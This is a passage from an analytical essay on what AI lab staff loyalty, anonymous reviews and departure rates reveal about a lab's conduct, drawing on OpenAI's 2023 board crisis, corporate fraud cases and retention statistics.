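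The lab, or preferably an outside body, would then ask leavers and stayers the same questions, such as whether the lab kept its safety commitments and whether they could object without being punished. Some leavers won't answer, but knowing how many there are still helps. In the example that began with 100 employees, a survey of the 82 who stayed finds that 67 are content. The 18 who left might all have been troubled or all have been content, so between 67 and 85 of the original 100 were content. Readers could not work out that range if the lab published only that 82% of the remaining staff were content.

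Safety teams need separate departure figures because they are too small to have much effect on the company-wide rate. If the 56 departures that PatrickLV counted include all 14 in Kokotajlo's estimate, OpenAI lost 47% of its AGI safety staff and 6% of everyone else, for a company-wide rate of 7%.

Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind for an AI lab. Sherwood News came closest by following a fixed list of names, but everyone on the list had signed the letter supporting Altman. Sherwood recorded whether they had changed employers but did not ask them why or what they thought of OpenAI. PatrickLV added people missing from the list, but could identify them only when they left. Each lab has the complete staff records that such a study would need.

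## How well has staff loyalty matched what came out later?

When OpenAI's employees signed their letter in November 2023, almost none of them could check whether Altman had misled the board. Since then a law firm has reviewed the dismissal, several of the people involved have testified under oath, and reporters have seen internal records. This evidence mostly supports the staff's complaint that the directors handled the dismissal badly. It also gives considerable support to the directors' complaint about Altman's candour.

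### The law firm's review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the promised independent review. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale's criticisms of the old board are close to the staff's. It found that the directors had rushed to dismiss Altman without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or letting him answer their concerns. It also found that they had failed to foresee that his dismissal would destabilise the company. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Lightcap had told staff much the same in his memo that weekend.

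The summary does not settle whether Altman had been candid. WilmerHale concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". He could have misled the directors without their being obliged to dismiss him. The lawyers also concluded that the board's public statement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, accurately described its reasons, so the directors believed the accusation, though they could have been wrong.

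Outsiders cannot check the summary. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that the lawyers had submitted a report and that OpenAI had not published it, but in April 2026 the New Yorker reported that no written report existed. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. According to the passages thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", and some board members said doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

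thezvi calls the investigation "mostly fake", which goes too far, since the lawyers did criticise the dismissal in detail and did not declare Altman honest. But Taylor and Summers had joined a board whose first major act was to bring him back, and a written report would have let others check their reading of the evidence. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but that he was too removed from the process to judge it.

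### What colleagues said under oath

Musk's lawsuit brought the directors' reasons into open court. In video testimony in May 2026, Toner said no single event had led to the dismissal. The board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This matches what a person familiar with the board's thinking told Axios in 2023.

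Toner had voted for the dismissal and lost her board seat over it, so she had a reason to defend it. Murati's testimony is harder to discount because she had worked to bring Altman back and had signed the staff letter. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that she said in video testimony that he had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth. By then she ran a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, but her complaints went back to her time at OpenAI, when she supplied much of the material that Sutskever gave the board.

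Altman rejected these descriptions and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say so.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit structure, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Even a ruling on that claim would not have determined whether Altman misled his directors in 2023, because his firing was only part of the evidence about his character. OpenAI's victory is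 therefore no evidence that the staff were right about him, and the hostile testimony is not a finding by the court.

### Sutskever's memo and his signature

Sutskever had written the case against Altman, so he knew more about it than almost anyone else who signed the letter. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his October 2025 testimony, shows how he came to write it.

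Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. He waited because it did not seem feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". After several people left the board in quick succession, he raised his concerns with the independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for screenshots, and Sutskever put together a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He told a lawyer who asked that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

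He sent the memo in a form that would disappear because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would "find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

The memo had weaknesses as evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked several of the stories with the people involved. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought about a safety review, but he had never asked Kwon. In another, he repeated something Murati said she had heard from Lightcap. Sutskever testified that he had believed Murati completely and had not thought to ask the others. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he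 said no.

Sutskever also misjudged the staff. He told the lawyers he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. Over the weekend, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but said that at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'". The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and Sutskever was very unhappy about it.

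On Monday Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return and publicly said he regretted his part in the board's actions. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he said at the trial he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He also stood by the memo, telling the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

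Money does not obviously explain Sutskever's signature. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that Saturday, though his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. That stake makes his testimony against Altman somewhat more believable, because testifying could cost him money. On the other hand, he now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence.

Sutskever signed the list in 2023 because he believed that the alternative to Altman was the end of OpenAI. He would have signed whether he considered Altman honest or a habitual liar, so his signature was almost no evidence about Altman's candour, even though he was the best-informed person on the list. An engineer who took it as a sign that the accusation had collapsed would have been wrong about what he thought.

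Other insiders knew some of the same facts and judged them differently. One episode in the memo concerned Pachocki, who had resigned on the day of the dismissal. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied in that episode, and when a lawyer asked what the lie was, he said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Pachocki may not have known about the conflict, or may have thought it was ordinary management. His resignation is still evidence in Altman's favour.

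### What happened to the safety promises

Some of the later revelations concern OpenAI's commitments rather than Altman's dealings with his directors. In mid-2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the superalignment team. Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved the team, that the company had never kept this promise. The New Yorker later reported that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips.

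OpenAI disputes at least part of this account. In the passage thezvi quotes, its denial follows the researchers' belief that the company was saving better hardware for work that made money. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, while the four people gave a share of what it had while the team was working. If OpenAI's total had doubled since the pledge, the promised amount would have been 10% of the new total. But for 1% to 2% to match the pledge, the total would have had to grow ten- to twentyfold, and the team lasted less than a year. OpenAI had planned to spread the computing power over four years, which could excuse a slow start, but it closed the team long before the four years were up.

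Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". He also said that when he complained about the shortage, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If he is right, some safety researchers stayed at OpenAI partly because they believed a promise the company did not keep. An outsider who took their staying as a sign that OpenAI was serious about safety would have been relying on the same promise.

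Few of the 747 signatories could have known how much computing power OpenAI was giving one research team. Members of that team were in a position to know, and most of them were missing from the first 505 names. Their absence was a better guide to OpenAI's conduct on this issue than the total number of signatures, although they may have had other reasons for not signing.

The New Yorker also reported that Microsoft had made an early ChatGPT available to people in India before a mandatory safety review was complete. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it, and McCauley found out only when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". That employee may well have signed the letter a year or so later, as nearly everyone did, but McCauley learned far more from the private question than she could have from the signature.

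Altman did not use the old promises as his standard when he spoke to the magazine. According to Tech Brew, he said his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

Staff did sometimes object to conduct they could see. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed raising money by playing governments off against each other, a scheme known internally as the "countries plan". The New Yorker reports that the company dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser, thought Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of war between great powers. Brockman says he was never serious about the plan. If Hedley's account is right, there were some things OpenAI's employees would not accept, and their loyalty was better evidence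 about plans they had heard about than about dealings they couldn't see.

### Two campaigns to bring back a boss

Employees at other companies have also tried to bring back a leader, and two well-known cases turned out differently. Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in June 2017 under pressure from large investors. Within days, more than 1,000 employees, fewer than one in ten of Uber's staff, had signed an internal petition asking for him to return in an operational role. Most employees therefore had no trouble not signing.

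Uber's staff knew much more about their company's failings than OpenAI's did. In February Susan Fowler, a former engineer, had published an account of sexual harassment at Uber and of a personnel department that protected the man responsible. Uber had dismissed more than 20 people after an investigation of staff complaints, and an outside review had recommended reducing Kalanick's responsibilities. Those who signed presumably thought that Kalanick's drive had built the company and could be separated from these problems, or that he could change.

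In November 2017 Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, disclosed that hackers had stolen the data of 57 million riders and drivers the year before. Uber had paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the theft secret, and Kalanick had known about it for months before he resigned. Few of the petitioners could have heard of it. They knew an unusual amount about how Uber treated its staff, but their support was not evidence of how honest it was with its customers.

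Employees of Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, took a much greater risk. In June 2014 a board controlled by a rival branch of the owning family dismissed the chain's president, Arthur T. Demoulas. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, managers joined them, and shelves in about 70 stores emptied while customers shopped elsewhere. The 25,000 staff had no union, and no other company had offered to hire them all, as Microsoft had offered to do for OpenAI's staff. The company fired eight of the organisers. After about six weeks, Demoulas agreed to buy out his relatives for more than $1.5 billion and returned.

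The workers were judging how Demoulas treated staff, which they knew at first hand. Under him the company had shared its profits with them, promoted from within and made up a large loss in their retirement fund after the 2008 financial crisis. They expected the other branch of the family to take more money out of the business. Market Basket kept growing after his return and continued to share its profits, so they seem to have been right about how he treated staff.

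They could see much less of how he dealt with a board. In 2025 the directors, who by then answered mainly to his sisters, suspended and later dismissed him. They accused him of resisting their oversight and of planning another walkout, which he denied. The complaint about oversight resembles Toner's complaint about Altman. A cashier's loyalty in 2014 could not have shown whether the directors' complaint was fair.

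### Sincere staff at Theranos and Enron

Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's own machine handled only a small share of those tests and that some employees doubted its accuracy. At a company meeting afterwards, staff joined in an obscene chant against the reporter, John Carreyrou, according to his later book on the company.

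Much of Theranos's staff had no good way of telling whether its blood-testing machines worked. The company kept its departments apart and discouraged them from comparing notes, so a software engineer or a marketing manager relied largely on what the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, told them. Laboratory staff saw more. Two junior employees there, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, watched the machines fail quality checks, raised the problem internally and left in 2014. Theranos later voided two years of results from its machines, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. A vote of all staff in 2015 might well have produced a large majority for her. It would have counted the many uninformed employees equally with those who knew more, and it would have excluded Shultz and Cheung because they had already left.

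Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, is a harder case for anyone who trusts loyalty more when employees risk something for it. At the end of 2000, its employees had about 60% of their retirement savings in Enron shares. Part of that came from Enron's own contributions, made in shares that younger staff could not sell, but many employees also chose to risk their own savings on the company, which is a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter.

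Enron's employees were sincere but wrong, because executives had hidden the company's debts in partnerships that few employees understood. Sherron Watkins, a vice president who did understand them, warned the chairman in August 2001 that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". A costly signal shows that people believe what they are expressing, but it can show that they are right only if they also have the relevant facts.

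Employees can speak well of a company that is committing fraud even when their answers are confidential. In 2000, Fortune put Enron on its list of the 100 best American companies to work for, which relied heavily on confidential staff surveys. Enron's employees apparently liked their jobs and didn't know the accounts were false.

Measuring how often staff loyalty misleads requires data from many companies, including ordinary ones. A few famous cases like Enron and Theranos can't show this, because people remember them for ending in scandal and rarely write about companies where loyal staff turned out to be right.

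### What employee reviews predict

Several research teams have used Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously, to study whether staff opinion is related to misconduct. In *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk*, Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch (2017) averaged 1.1 million ratings from 2008 to 2015 and matched them with financial data. This gave them 14,282 firm-years (each is one company in one year) from 3,983 public companies. They then checked whether the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had taken action over false accounts from each firm-year.

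Companies with happier staff were less likely to have committed a fraud that the SEC pursued. Each additional star for job satisfaction, on a scale of one to five, was associated with about 34% lower odds of fraud, after correcting for which companies receive reviews at all. The odds were about 33% lower for each additional star for senior leaders, and about 13% lower for each additional star for culture and values.

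These are weak signals when applied to a single company. Only about one firm-year in 1,000 in the sample involved such a fraud. If a typical company has a 0.1% chance, an otherwise similar company rated one star lower has a chance of about 0.15%. The result also depends on only about 14 frauds. When Ji and colleagues looked at shareholder lawsuits, which are more common, an additional star was associated with only about 4% lower odds of being sued.

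The timing suggests that staff were not just reacting to bad news. Low ratings in the year of the fraud and the year before it were associated with later SEC action, while ratings in the year after were not. Ji and colleagues argue that managers who struggle to meet financial targets first make their staff unhappy by pressuring them, and then falsify the accounts. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that unhappy employees are more willing to report wrongdoing. In that case, their ratings would predict which companies get caught rather than which ones cheat.

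The link was strongest at companies with relatively few independent directors, where each additional star for job satisfaction was associated with about 50% lower odds of fraud. The researchers found no clear relationship at companies with more independent boards. If this holds for AI labs, staff opinion would be most worth watching at a lab whose directors have little independence from its chief executive.

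The employees whose ratings fall are often the ones who know most. Zhou and Makridis (2019), in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, found that overall ratings were 0.20 standard deviations lower during the misconduct. The drop was concentrated among older employees, those who worked in the same state as the headquarters and those likely to be managers, so an average over the whole workforce would have hidden much of the early warning. After the misconduct became public, ratings fell by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly among less educated and newer staff, who had apparently learned of it from the news.

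Poor pay does not seem to explain the early drop. *Firm Reputation Following Accounting Frauds* found that salaries were 5.9% higher during the years of misconduct. Staff who can see what is happening can lose confidence in a company even when it pays them more.

Zhou and Makridis also tested whether employee ratings improve forecasts of misconduct. They ranked firm-years by estimated risk and checked what share of those with misconduct fell in the riskiest quarter. The share was 61.54% with financial data alone and 84.62% with employee ratings added. Those percentages match 8 and 11 cases out of 13, so the improvement may come from as few as three cases. Most companies in the riskiest quarter would also be innocent. If one firm-year in 1,000 involves fraud, a sample of 10,000 would have 2,500 firm-years in the riskiest quarter, and only about 8 of those would be fraudulent.

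Employees' written reviews may be more useful than their star ratings. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) used software to find words that were more common in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that did not. Their data covered more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016 and a vocabulary of over 11,500 words, according to *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate violations, reports that these words included "favoritism", "harass", "hostile" and "strict".

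Campbell and Shang tested the resulting measure on data they had not used to build it. It improved predictions of future violations even after they accounted for star ratings, company size, press coverage and past offences. It worked best for longer-term risk at companies with little history of misconduct, where outsiders have the least other information. It also rose before employees filed formal whistleblower complaints.

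European evidence is similar. *Investigating the Role of Organisational Behaviour in Corporate Scandals* (Reader and Gillespie, 2024) analysed 3.8 million words of staff reviews from 218 companies and linked scandals to workplaces where employees described heavy pressure to meet targets.

### Why an anonymous review can tell more than a signature

None of these researchers needed employees to accuse anyone of fraud. A bank clerk who writes that her sales targets are impossible may not know that colleagues elsewhere are opening fake accounts, as Wells Fargo employees did on a huge scale. But she is describing her own experience, which helps a reader judge the risk. Each employee who signed the OpenAI letter endorsed the same text, most of it about negotiations she had not seen.

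Anonymity also removes most of the reasons to misstate an opinion. Nobody, including a returning chief executive, can reward an employee for a favorable review or blame her for not posting one. Reviewers usually write at different times and without seeing a running total in the news, so their opinions are more independent than signatures collected in a day. Former employees can also post reviews, so the reviews include some critics whom a letter from current staff leaves out.

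Signing a letter also can't show degrees of support, whereas an anonymous reviewer can give three stars, praise her colleagues and complain about the leadership. In November 2023, Sutskever roughly believed that Altman should not run OpenAI but that losing him that week would be worse. He could have said so in a review, but his signature on the letter looked the same as one from someone with complete confidence in Altman.

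Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of staff at a well-run lab and 30% at a badly run one have serious complaints about its conduct, and that almost everyone at either lab would sign a letter supporting its leaders. Such a letter would be almost no help in telling the two labs apart. But if 50 employees chosen at random write honest, independent reviews and 15 of them complain, that result is about 2,000 times as likely at the badly run lab as at the well-run one. With 10 reviews and 3 complaints, it is still nearly five times as likely.

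Reviewers are not a random sample of employees. People with strong feelings are more likely to write, although Glassdoor reduces this bias by asking visitors to contribute a review before they can read others freely. Employers can also encourage contented staff to post. Employees with equity have a reason to avoid harming the company's reputation even in anonymous reviews, a possibility Ji and colleagues raise.

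AI labs present further difficulties. The companies in these studies averaged 92 reviews each in 2015, but a lab's safety team may have only a few dozen members, and a reviewer who mentions a shortage of computing power for alignment research would be easy to identify. The researchers could also check their predictions against decades of SEC cases. There is no comparable record of AI labs that broke safety commitments or misled their boards, so nobody yet knows which words in a lab's reviews are warning signs.

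## What does a low departure rate show?

Most researchers list their employers on LinkedIn, so a data company can work out who has left a lab even if nobody there feels free to speak. A low departure rate shows that the people who know the lab best are content with it only if more of them would have left had the lab behaved badly.

### The latest figures

The most widely quoted figures come from a talent report by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). The firm calculated each lab's retention rate, in this case the share of a group of employees still at the company after two years. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, these employees were hired between 2021 and early 2023. The firm's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), gives no retention rate for any lab.

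In the newest comparison, Zeki Data, a British company, counted how many researchers and advanced engineers each lab hired for every one who left. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results. The yearly departure rate in the table is the rate that would produce SignalFire's two-year figure.

| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied yearly departure rate | Hires per departure (Nolan) |
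|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |
| xAI | no figure | no figure | no figure |

SignalFire's figures are rough. Some people leave dates out of their LinkedIn profiles or forget to update them. The Meta figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. Profiles also don't show whether someone quit or lost their job. Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023, which probably account for many of its departures.

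Anthropic was still small when it hired the people in SignalFire's group. If there were 150 of them, chance alone could move the retention rate by about six percentage points in either direction, so Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind could easily be due to chance. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) points out that short histories and small staffs make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), a separate study of how long engineers stay at their companies, leaves out the newer AI labs for lack of long-term data.

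The 80% figure is also a poor guide to Anthropic today. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates their median tenure at roughly nine months. Anthropic has not published its own figure. If Kedrosky is roughly right, half of its staff have had little time to become disillusioned and leave.

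Zeki's ratio has a different weakness because it depends on hiring as much as on departures. A lab that loses 100 researchers in a year and hires 1,000 has a ratio of 10. If it hires only 200 the next year and still loses 100, the ratio falls to 2. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, and slower hiring could explain part of that drop.

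Anthropic's fast growth also makes its ratio look better. Zeki estimates that since 2022 Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, compared with 97% at OpenAI. If both labs grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7% of the researchers it had at the start of the year and OpenAI lost about 21%. That is a threefold difference, smaller than the fourfold gap between their ratios.

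SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. These engineers had worked at OpenAI or DeepMind but knew Anthropic mostly by reputation, so their moves are better evidence about the labs they left than about Anthropic. SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff to recruit from. It attributed Anthropic's advantage to factors such as researchers' autonomy, flexible working and the popularity of its products with developers, all of which a lab could have while breaking its safety commitments.

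### Founders who stay and founders who leave

SignalFire left out xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, because it was too new. The best available substitute is data on its co-founders' departures. Six of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The other five had reportedly left by 28 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

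Ordinary turnover is very unlikely to explain why all eleven left. If each had a 20% chance of leaving each year and they decided independently, the chance of all of them leaving within three years would be about 1 in 2,700. They presumably shared some reasons, and Musk's management is the obvious candidate. Wayt writes in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that when Musk focuses on a problem, he either fires people or makes them so miserable that they quit. Musk said that xAI was "not built right the first time around".

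At least one founder, Greg Yang, gave a medical reason for stepping back. He had been diagnosed with Lyme disease, according to Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026), though he thought overwork at xAI had brought out the symptoms. The departures are fairly good evidence that xAI was a hard place to work, but much weaker evidence about how it tested its models or whether it kept its promises.

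Anthropic still has all seven of its co-founders, named in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Their loyalty is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct because founders who approve of how the lab behaves are mostly approving of their own decisions. They also control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a company whose first members, according to Anthropic's filing, are the seven founders. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts each founder's stake at about $19.9 billion.

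Their staying does suggest that they have not had a serious falling-out. Most of them had already walked out of OpenAI, so they were capable of doing it again. Any of them who came to believe that the others were being reckless could also have afforded to leave. The seven sold shares worth about $280 million each when Anthropic went public, according to Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026).

### A safety team of ten with no departures

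An outsider who cares about safety might watch only a lab's safety team. Suppose the team has ten members and none leaves for a year. Suppose also that each member decides independently, with a 10% chance of leaving in a year if the lab behaves well and a 20% chance if it behaves badly. These chances are invented but close to the lowest and highest yearly rates that SignalFire's figures imply.

The probability that nobody leaves is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%, at the well-behaved lab. At the badly behaved lab it is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or 11%. The likelihood ratio is about 3.2, which raises an outsider's confidence in the lab from 50% to 76%. In general, if g is the yearly chance of leaving a well-behaved lab, b the chance of leaving a badly behaved one and n the number of people watched for a year, the ratio is

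((1 − g) / (1 − b))ⁿ.

The result depends on the gap between g and b. If equity and a lack of alternatives keep almost everyone in place, g might be 5% and b 6%, so a year without departures would be almost no evidence of good conduct. It would be strong evidence if staff could leave easily and would do so over bad conduct, because b might then be 30% with g still at 5%.

| Yearly chance of leaving (good conduct / bad conduct) | No departures if conduct is good | No departures if conduct is bad | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
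|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 6% | 60% | 54% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 10% / 20% | 35% | 11% | 3.2 | 76% |
| 5% / 30% | 60% | 3% | 21 | 95% |

An outsider who knows only that nobody left can't tell which row applies. A low departure rate is evidence of good conduct only if bad conduct would have made people leave.

It is fairly common for a small team to go a year without a departure. According to SignalFire, about 9% of engineers at twelve large technology companies leave each year. At that rate, a team of ten has a 39% chance of losing no one in a year, whatever its employer's conduct.

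For the same reason, a single departure need not be alarming. If each of the ten employees has a 10% chance of leaving a well-behaved lab and a 20% chance of leaving a badly behaved one, losing exactly one has a likelihood ratio of 1.4. This slightly favours good conduct, because a badly behaved lab would usually have lost more. Losing two has a ratio of 0.64 and lowers confidence in the lab's good conduct from 50% to 39%. These figures apply only when the reasons for leaving are unknown.

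Colleagues often influence each other's decisions to leave, which weakens the evidence. If the ten people in the 10% and 20% example belong to two close groups that each stay or leave together, the outsider is observing two decisions instead of ten, and the ratio falls from 3.2 to about 1.3. Several members of OpenAI's superalignment team left within months of each other, which is a reason to take this seriously.

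Watching for longer helps only if conduct affects departures. After a second year without departures, the ratio rises to about 10.5 in the 10% and 20% case, but only to 1.2 in the 5% and 6% case.

Someone who gives up on safety work may also move to another team without leaving the company. SignalFire's study of engineers notes that large companies can move people between subsidiaries, so an engineer tired of Google Search can work on Android. An outsider judging a safety team should therefore count transfers out of it as well as resignations.

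### What keeps people in place

Unvested equity delays departures, as the turnover research found, and a rising valuation gives employees more reason to stay. Cameron reports that Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and the company went public at $83. Someone who left with 10,000 unvested options at that average price would forfeit about $800,000. The strength of this incentive depends on the company's commercial success, which may have little to do with its conduct.

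The same rise in value can raise the departure rate at a competitor. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had left recently for several reasons, including the appeal of getting stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. DeepMind staff hold shares in Google's parent company, which is already so large that its share price is unlikely to multiply in the same way. Part of the gap in departure rates between DeepMind and Anthropic may therefore reflect how much employees expected their shares to rise.

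Anthropic's listing will only gradually reduce the financial pressure on employees to stay. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, with another 35% becoming eligible after the company's 2026 earnings. According to Huxiu, most ordinary employees have to sell through prearranged plans with a 60-day wait. Low turnover during the winter of 2026–27 will therefore be weak evidence that employees approve of the company's conduct.

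Contracts can also keep people from leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that labs were trying to keep elite researchers with very high pay and strict non-competes, clauses that stop people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, does not enforce such clauses against ordinary employees, but British courts can. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had put some of its British staff under non-competes lasting up to a year, in some cases while continuing to pay them.

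Even with pay, a year away from AI research can damage a career because the field moves so fast. Paid leave also distorts retention statistics, since a researcher may go on listing DeepMind as her employer until the leave ends, and an outsider could learn of her resignation a year late. This may have raised DeepMind's 78% retention rate a little.

Immigration rules discourage some kinds of departure more than others. A foreign researcher on an H-1B, a common American work visa, needs an employer to sponsor her, and if she leaves her job she generally has no more than 60 days to find another sponsor. A competing lab would readily sponsor a strong researcher, so the visa does little to stop her from changing labs. But the visa makes it much harder for her to resign in protest with no job arranged, or to spend a year writing about what she saw.

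Some Chinese staff face a more direct barrier. In March 2025, The Information reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. These employees could presumably still join another Chinese company, but working for a foreign lab or speaking freely from abroad would be much harder. If few researchers leave such a lab for jobs overseas, outsiders learn almost nothing about whether its staff approve of it.

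Other people stay because they believe in the mission. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and that Amodei worries AI workers are putting money before mission. If the question works, it should select people who care less about pay. But such people might respond to misconduct either by resigning at once, because the lab had betrayed its purpose, or by forgiving a great deal, because they thought the purpose too important to abandon.

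Even an unselfish employee can have a financial reason to stay. According to Huxiu, about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches their equity donations. Someone who plans to give her shares to charity would have less to give if she left before they vested.

A dissatisfied researcher also needs somewhere better to go, and one who wants to build the most advanced models has few possible employers. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 60% joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If every lab weakened its safety testing in the same year, the labs might not lose anyone over it. Departure rates can show that staff think a lab is worse than its competitors, but they are a poor guide to whether the whole industry is behaving badly.

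These barriers do not stop everyone, and DeepMind is a partial example of conduct driving people out. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. The new rules made it harder to publish research that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

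Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the lab began losing ground in the talent market at about the same time. The timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the departures, since staff also mentioned low morale, aggressive offers from rivals and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Still, researchers could plausibly have left over a rule that delayed their own papers, because they noticed it immediately and had a personal reason to mind. A decision to shorten a safety test might affect the public far more but cause fewer resignations, because most staff would never hear of it.

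### Employees who refused more money

The strongest evidence from retention is that some people stayed when leaving would have made them rich. In 2025, when Meta was offering some researchers a reported $100 million or more, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not match its offers. According to OODA Loop, he thought matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. If Anthropic had matched the offers, the researchers could have stayed without giving up the money, and their refusals would have been weaker evidence.

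Some of the refusals turned out to be profitable. Investors valued Anthropic at about $58 billion in the spring of 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it went public. Ignoring dilution, $3.9 million of unvested equity at the earlier valuation would have grown to about $100 million. A researcher who turned down $100 million from Meta ended up richer if she had more than $3.9 million of unvested equity at that valuation and stayed long enough for it to vest.

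But she could not have known this at the time. If she expected Anthropic's value to triple, she would have needed about $33 million of unvested equity for staying to be worth $100 million. A colleague with $5 million of unvested equity and the same forecast would have expected to give up about $85 million by staying. People who cared mainly about money would rarely make that sacrifice.

No public record shows how many people Meta approached or how many refused, so outsiders have to rely largely on the chief executives' claims. Zeki's figures offer some independent support for those claims. Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in 2025, and even allowing for its rapid growth, it doesn't look like a lab that had lost its best people to Meta.

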